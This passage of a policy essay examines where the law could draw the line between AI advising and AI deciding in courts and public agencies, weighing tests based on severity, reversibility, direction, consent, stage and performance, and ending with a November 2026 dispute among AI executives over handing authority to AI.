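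Vos also argues that, whatever article 6 means, the right to a human judge in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases is so deeply rooted in the constitution that only legislation could remove it. This claim is easier to defend than one based on article 6, but it protects people less, because the British parliament could abolish a right that rests only on constitutional tradition with an ordinary statute. If article 6 requires a human judge, abolishing the right would breach the Convention.

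In an earlier lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, delivered in Edinburgh in April, Vos (2026) offers another reason for treating courts differently. He observes that a government may use AI to work out someone's pension, but a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge the result. This is a good reason to have a human at the end of the process but a weaker reason to have one at the start, because a human appeal would preserve the last chance even if software made the first ruling. Vos leaves open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

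Vos also predicted in Edinburgh that parties' acceptance of machine decisions would "rapidly become automatic" once they saw the savings in time and money. That prediction is in tension with his demand for fully informed consent, because people who accept something automatically, such as a website's terms, have often stopped thinking about it. And if the alternative is to wait two years for a judge, some people will choose the machine only because they can't wait that long.

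### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration, in which the parties agree to settle a dispute outside court, provides an early test of consent. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international branch (AAA-ICDR) announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Vos was unsure whether the ceiling for these disputes was $25,000 or $50,000. The software evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which is the equivalent of a court's judgment. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft's reasoning and decision.

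Human review may also make an arbitration award easier to enforce. Under the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. Vos expects some losing parties to raise that objection to machine-made awards. The objection would presumably be harder to make if a human had properly reviewed the award.

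This is an easy setting for consent because both sides are usually businesses, only money is at stake, and no one has to judge whether a witness is lying. If many firms sign up, that will be evidence that they trust the process with disputes over modest sums. It will reveal little about whether an asylum seeker could freely give up a human judge. It also will not show that firms would accept a machine whose decisions nobody checks, because the service includes a human reviewer. The most useful figures to publish would be how often reviewers change a draft and how long they spend on each one.

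### When does assistance become a decision?

Consent matters only if people can tell when a machine has made the decision. Vos finds this the hardest part of the subject. The programs that lawyers use for research can also answer the question the court has to decide, and they do so much faster than a judge can check their answers. He predicts that a judge who receives 1,000 proposed decisions will approve them under pressure of time and money, and he has the same worry about China's sentencing system.

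A judge would need about 71 seven-hour days to review 1,000 of the software's proposals at half an hour each. A court that bought the software to clear a backlog is unlikely to allow that much time. Without that review, the parties would in effect receive a machine's judgment, and nobody would have asked for their consent because officially a judge decided.

Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, would limit AI according to the task it performs. The PR Newswire press release *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) reports on a speech he gave in Brisbane in October. He finds the case for AI most compelling when it acquires information, more qualified when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and most limited when it formulates the court's reasons. The table applies his scale and two sets of official rules to an LLM in the bail hearing.

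| What the judge asks for | India's draft regulations | England and Wales | Menon's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the defendant's record | Allowed | In pilots, and the judge must verify it | Strongest case |
| An estimate of his risk of missing court | Prohibited | May not displace her own assessment | More qualified |
| A proposed outcome | Prohibited for bail | May not determine the outcome | More qualified |
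| Reasons for the order | Drafting help allowed, but the judgment must be hers | May not displace her reasoning | Weakest case |

Writing the reasons for a decision is arguably the last task a judge should hand to AI, even though the defendant cares most about the outcome, because writing them tests the decision. A judge who tries to explain why no condition of release would work sometimes finds that one would. If an LLM writes the explanation, it will produce a plausible one for either outcome, and the judge won't discover the flaw in her decision.

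It also matters whether the judge decides before or after consulting AI, which Menon's scale doesn't capture. Suppose a judge reads the file, decides to release the man and lists her grounds, then asks an LLM to turn them into an order. She has used AI to formulate reasons, but she reached the decision herself. Another judge asks for a proposed outcome before opening the file, then writes the whole order herself. On Menon's scale, the second judge's use is more acceptable, although the software probably had much more influence on the outcome. The Pakistani study's distinction between carrying out a judge's conclusion and supplying one handles this better.

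Menon accepts that a sound use of AI can become unsafe because of how a court organises its work. He warns of over-reliance, of judges losing their skills, and of "hidden institutional delegation". The last could happen, for example, if a court set caseloads that judges could meet only by accepting AI drafts. No judge would have chosen to hand over her decisions, and a rule addressed to individual judges would not prevent the delegation.

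Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, looks instead at the type of case and is open to automating small civil claims. An argument over an unpaid invoice rarely touches a fundamental right, and a creditor owed £300 may prefer a quick decision to a perfect one. Vos also thinks people will come to accept machine decisions in small disputes at first instance, on economic grounds. A limit based on the sum in dispute is simpler to apply than Menon's because the sum is easy to check. But the sum is a rough guide to how much a case matters, since a tenant may need a £600 deposit back before she can rent anywhere else. For now, the English position statement rules out automating small claims because it bans letting AI determine the outcome of any case.

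### What if a litigant says the judge let AI decide?

A party who suspects that software decided the case needs a legal test for improper delegation and a way to prove that it occurred. In *FJL v TGO*, the South African judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished software that only helps the judge from software that acts as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance", as ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports. She added that the author is responsible for accuracy.

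The lawyer Vanessa Manson takes this to mean that judges may use AI to summarise, research, edit and draft, provided they check its work and remain fully responsible for the judgment. On that reading, a litigant can't win merely by showing that a judge used a chatbot.

Including verification in the test is useful because a judge who writes every word herself might still ask a chatbot whether her authorities are real. Another South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, decided in January 2025, shows the danger of this seemingly cautious use. Lawyers had cited nine cases, of which only two existed. Judge Bezuidenhout typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT as an experiment, and it wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. A judge who relied on that answer would have let the machine settle a point of law while believing that she was checking it.

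The distinction doesn't specify how much a judge must check for the software to remain an assistant. A judge who looks up every citation in a draft has verified its accuracy, but she may still have taken the outcome from the machine. The distinction also doesn't specify how a litigant could prove this. South Africa's judges resolved in July 2026 that there should be clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, but the draft policy was still unfinished in October.

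It will often be difficult to prove that a judge relied on AI to decide a case. The style of an opinion is poor evidence, because a judge may use AI only to polish sentences after deciding everything herself. The best evidence would be a record of what she asked, when she asked it and how far her final order differs from the answer. JudgeGPT kept such a record, and researchers used it to find that a fifth of prompts asked for a substantial part of the judging. If a judge used a public chatbot on her own phone, the court would have no record of its own.

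Giving litigants the whole log might also discourage judges from asking useful questions, since judges often try out arguments that they later reject and may not want the losing side to read them. A court could instead keep the log sealed and let an appeal judge inspect it when a party has shown good grounds for suspicion. The appeal judge could then check whether the original judge had formed her own view before asking the machine for one.

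## Where could the boundary be drawn?

Lawmakers need a test that separates the decisions a machine may make from those on which it may only advise. A log of a judge's prompts might show whether she or a chatbot decided a case, but not whether the case needed a judge. One test lets machines apply rules but not standards, though it doesn't settle who decides whether a rule fits the case. Six other tests depend on how bad the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, whether the person gains or loses, whether they agreed, when a human steps in, and how well the machine performs.

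### How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it?

Official rules rely most on severity. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI provides that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Global Partners Digital (2021), an organisation that works on human rights online, called this too weak and wanted human involvement wherever a machine's decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. UNESCO's wording might not cover a six-month jail sentence, because that is not a matter of life and death. The stricter version would require human involvement even for a parking fine, because a fine has legal effects.

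Canada draws the boundary by scoring severity. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores more than half the points reaches Level III, where a human must make the final decision. But the questions about the effect on people's rights, health and income carry at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for the data the system uses. A system that scored all 52 and no other risk points would get 31%, which is Level II, and could make the final decision without a human.

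A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards may also deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 96 points (57%, Level III) would drop to about 82 (48%, Level II) and no longer need a human to decide. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the deduction does not reduce the harm to a person the system wrongly refuses.

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also uses reversibility. It describes the effects of Level I decisions as often reversible and brief, and those of Level IV decisions as often irreversible and perpetual. Reversibility is easier to judge than severity when the harm is a loss of money, but losing money often leads to other kinds of harm. An agency can easily repay three months of benefits, for example, but the claimant may have lost their flat in the meantime, and the agency can't get it back.

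Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on how fast the agency corrects mistakes and whether it keeps paying claimants until it has heard them. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. An asylum seeker who waits three years for a human decision doesn't get those years back, even if the answer is yes.

### May a machine say yes but not no?

A direction test would let a machine grant what a person asks for but leave every refusal to a human. It is more a feature of particular programmes than a general theory. Kentucky's automatic release of people arrested for low-level offences works this way. The law professor Colleen Chien wants states to clear eligible people's criminal records automatically, without an application. Canada's Directive applies a weaker version of the test to explanations. Above the lowest impact levels, a department must give the client an individual explanation if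 it denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action.

Drawing the boundary between granting and refusing requests is attractive because a person who gets what she asked for rarely needs anyone to answer for the decision or to hear her side. But granting one person's request often harms somebody else. If a court gives a father custody, the mother loses it. If a council gives one family its last empty house, the next family stays in a hostel. Releasing a man accused of attacking his wife benefits him and may endanger her. This boundary works best where nobody else has a strong claim, as with clearing an old conviction for a minor offence.

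### Consent, and a human on appeal

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person explicitly consent to an automated decision, and Sir Geoffrey Vos would make informed consent a condition of any machine judgment. But consent is less free when the alternative is worse, and a man in a police cell will probably accept whichever decision comes soonest. He also can't consent for other people. In a custody case, both parents would have to agree, and a young child, who has the most at stake, can't give consent.

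Under a stage test, the machine decides first, and the usual assumption is that a human decides any appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions, notes that humans have always reviewed human decisions, but an AI could review another AI's decisions. One submission claimed an innate right to have a human make the final decision. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability for human and machine decisions, which doesn't settle who should hear the appeal.

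*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) identifies a possible gap in the GDPR. If a person can use the right to contest a decision separately from the right to human intervention, a company could respond with another fully automated decision. That might be enough to correct a mistyped income. It would do little for someone whose case the model gets wrong, because the same model would probably repeat the error.

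### Lobel's case for taking humans out

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks severity points the wrong way. The argument that Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, makes runs roughly like this:

1. The higher the stakes, the more an error costs.
2. So the higher the stakes, the more it matters to use whichever decision-maker errs less.
3. Where evidence shows that this is a machine, the law should let it act without a human.
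4. In some cases the law should go further, by giving people a right to demand automation, imposing a duty to provide it, or forbidding humans to intervene.

Lobel's best example is aviation, where international rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Pilots train for this and hand the controls to the autopilot where a small error would be most dangerous. Lobel complains that lawmakers hold AI to a double standard, listing its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare AI and people on accuracy, consistency and speed, and also on how many people each can serve, how well others can understand its decisions and trace its failures, how fast it is likely to improve, and who is liable.

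The second step is right, and supporters of a severity test must answer it. But in many of the gravest decisions, it is hard to establish that the machine errs less. An altimeter shows within seconds whether an aircraft is holding its height, whereas nobody finds out whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come to court, and an asylum office seldom learns what happened to the people it refused.

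Lobel is also too confident about some of her legal examples. She writes that evidence shows tools such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall. The simulations with New York data supported this, but the results from real courts in Kentucky and Dane County did not. She also cites a study by Amit Haim in which screening tools helped child protection workers and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. Those tools had advisory authority, so the study supports giving staff a good tool but isn't evidence for removing the staff.

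### Green's case for proof before use

Green, whose survey found little evidence behind human oversight policies, doesn't conclude that machines should act alone. He would make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it, in three steps:

- It checks whether the use crosses a "red line". Green mentions police facial recognition and predictive policing as uses that critics consider unjust however accurate they become.
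- It assesses how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by open and rigorous tests that are stricter when more is at stake.
- If people will work with the tool, it shows by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Laypeople could take part first, because such studies are quick, and then the officials who would use it.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Federal and state agencies could instead publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as they do with new regulations. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

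Green and Lobel agree more than their conclusions suggest. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely primarily or solely on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. They differ when the evidence is missing or the decision needs discretion, where Green keeps the human by default. Lobel replies, in effect, that keeping the human is also a choice with drawbacks, and that nobody made the existing staff pass a test. An agency could meet part of that objection by publishing the same error figures for its staff as for the software.

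The weakest part of Green's plan is the vote. Asylum seekers can't take part in elections, people accused of crimes have little political support, and a council might approve a tool because it is harsh. Approval can also go out of date. US immigration officials twice removed options from their risk tool after it was in use, so a legislature that had approved the original would have approved a tool quite different from the later versions. The plan would have to treat a new threshold or set of recommendations as a new tool.

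### Six tests, five cases

The table applies each test to a state pension calculated from a contribution record, a parking fine, detention before trial, an asylum claim, and a custody dispute between parents. "Machine" means that software could have final authority, at least at first, and "human" means that it could only advise.

| Test | Pension calculation | Parking fine | Pretrial detention | Asylum claim | Child custody |
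|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Human, if it is the person's main income | Machine | Human | Human | Human |
| Reversibility | Machine, if arrears arrive quickly | Machine | Human | Human for a refusal | Human |
| Direction | Unclear | Machine may cancel it, not impose it | Machine may release, not detain | Machine may grant, not refuse | No answer |
| Consent | Machine, if the pensioner agrees | Machine, if the driver agrees | Machine only if the defendant freely agrees | Machine only if the claimant freely agrees | Machine only if both parents agree |
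| Stage | Machine first | Machine first | Machine first, though the appeal comes after some time in jail | Machine first, if removal waits for the appeal | Machine first, if the child's home doesn't change before the appeal |
| Performance | Machine, after testing | Machine, after testing | Human for now | Human for now | Human for now |

Only the direction test would require an official to impose every parking fine. Few people would think that a good use of an official's time, so anyone who favours the test needs to exempt small penalties. The test is also hard to apply to amounts. If a woman expects a pension of £200 a week and the program awards £180, it has both granted her a pension and refused her part of the amount she expected.

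For pension calculations, severity and performance favor different answers. An error could leave someone unable to buy food, which suggests that a human should decide, but the task is arithmetic, and a clerk who redoes it by hand will probably add mistakes. A sensible rule for pensions would consider both how bad an error would be and how likely it is. It may be better to have people check the formula and the unusual records than approve each sum.

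The severity and direction tests give different results for granting asylum. Asylum is a grave matter, so under a severity test a human must make the whole decision. Under a direction test, software could accept a strong claim on the day it arrived, and officials would spend their time on the doubtful ones. Which test is better depends on how a country compares the harm of protecting someone who doesn't qualify with the harm of keeping a refugee waiting. A government that fears wrongful grants will want a human to decide grants as well as refusals.

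Detention shows how drawing the boundary by stage can conflict with drawing it by reversibility. An appeal preserves the defendant's last chance of a human decision but cannot restore the days he has already lost. Combining the two tests removes the conflict, because a machine could then decide first only where the harm can be delayed until the appeal. A custody order could be delayed in this way if the child stayed where she was, although in a long dispute that temporary arrangement gradually becomes the outcome.

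Performance favours a human in the last three columns for different reasons. In bail cases, courts can measure missed hearings among the people they release, and the simple tools now in use haven't proved better than judges. In custody cases, people don't agree on what to measure. A program might predict in which home a child would do better at school, but the parents could still reasonably disagree about whether that should decide custody.

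### An appeal that few people make

A right of appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person learns of the decision, knows they can appeal, does so in time and reaches a reviewer who decides correctly. If 40% of wrongly refused people appeal and the reviewer decides 80% of their cases correctly, appeals correct 320 of every 1,000 wrong refusals and leave 680 in place.

The 40% comes from Robodebt's 2015 pilots, where about that share of people made contact after the department wrote to them. It is a rough guide at best, since answering a letter takes less effort than appealing. There are few direct figures on how often people challenge automated decisions. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that 91% of UK adults have concerns about important decisions being automated, but that figure doesn't measure how many people file a challenge. Green notes that people subject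 to automated decisions often get no notice and no real chance to inspect or challenge them.

Few appeals can mean that the software rarely errs or that the people it wrongly refuses rarely appeal. An agency can find out which by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If 20 out of 200 turn out to be wrong, about one in ten people who did not appeal were denied something they were owed.

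An agency could also have a human review every refusal before it takes effect, instead of relying on appeals. If the agency issues 1,000 refusals a month and each review takes half an hour, that is 500 hours of work, enough for three to four full-time reviewers. That seems affordable for decisions about someone's only income, though probably not for parking fines.

### The people left in the human queue

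Automatic granting also has a drawback for people the software doesn't approve. Suppose an office has ten officers, who can decide exactly the 1,000 claims it gets each month. Software starts to grant the 700 simplest claims. The other 300 each take twice as long as the average claim, but ten officers could decide 500 of these a month, so everyone gets a faster answer.

If the agency then cuts the staff to five, they can decide only 250 a month, so the backlog grows by 50 people a month. After a year, 600 people are waiting, and someone who joins the queue will wait about two and a half months, while people with simple claims get an answer at once. No machine has refused anyone, so the agency has complied with the direction test. It would still comply if it set the software to grant almost nothing and left nearly everyone to wait.

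Applications are easiest for software to approve when the applicant has one employer, one address and complete records. A person who has moved between countries, worked for cash or fled without documents is more likely to wait in the queue, however good her claim is.

When software grants some claims and sends the rest to officers, the officers may become more suspicious of the claimants they see. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are valid and the software grants 700 of those. Of the 300 left, 100 are invalid, so an officer used to seeing one bad claim in ten now sees one in three and may start to distrust them all. An agency could reduce this effect by also sending officers some simple claims, chosen at random and unmarked, so that officers can infer less from the fact that a claim reached them. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is in practice. Agencies that grant claims automatically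 could at least publish waiting times for those claims and for the ones sent to officers.

### Should the line move as AI improves?

Under a performance test, the boundary should move as models improve. Once a model is better than officials at a task, accuracy is no longer a reason to keep officials on it. Improvement matters much less under the other tests. A better model doesn't make it easier to undo the harm of a week in jail, or make a frightened claimant's choice freer. Greater accuracy also doesn't address the view that a fellow citizen should pass judgment on a crime.

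The usual compromise is to have a human approve each output. As machines become more accurate, this becomes harder to defend as a way of reducing errors, because someone reviewing a very accurate machine can easily add more errors than they remove. Governments will then more often have to choose between letting the machine decide and keeping a human for reasons other than accuracy.

Moving the boundary safely requires more evidence than a good average score. If a program decides all 300 test cases correctly, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. But if 5% of claimants belong to a minority, only about 15 of those cases will be theirs, and a perfect score on 15 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% at the same confidence level. Each new version also needs testing, because a model that is better overall may be worse at something the old one did well.

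An agency that gives a machine final authority also has to be able to return that authority to people, which proved difficult in Arkansas after a court stopped the home care algorithm. To do so, the agency would need to keep some staff who still decide cases from scratch, which would reduce the savings.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people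 would want to hand AI the decisions on which lives and safety depend, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decide less well.

Rivals took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to keep agency over the future. He called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

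Amodei replied on 25 November that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He expects automating tasks to save many lives, but would limit how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision, and might slow or stop some uses that threaten jobs.

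In his full post, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei explains why he opposes AI government. Defenders of autocracy have long promised better and faster decisions. He thinks a society should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for such decisions, even if the promise were true. He defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the one about life-critical cases. Axios stood by its report.

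The executives all publicly reject government by AI. They disagree mainly about what people at Anthropic believe and whether slogans about human control change what any company builds. Amodei argued that the slogans don't, because every company is selling systems that automate larger and larger tasks.

His distinction is difficult to apply to courts and public agencies. Deciding whether to jail someone before trial is a particular task that starts with a file and ends with an order, but it is also an act of government. If it counts as a task, there would be a strong case, as in Lobel's argument, for giving it to a machine that did it better. If it counts as governing, Amodei's argument against autocracy applies, and the decision should not go to a machine however low its error rate.
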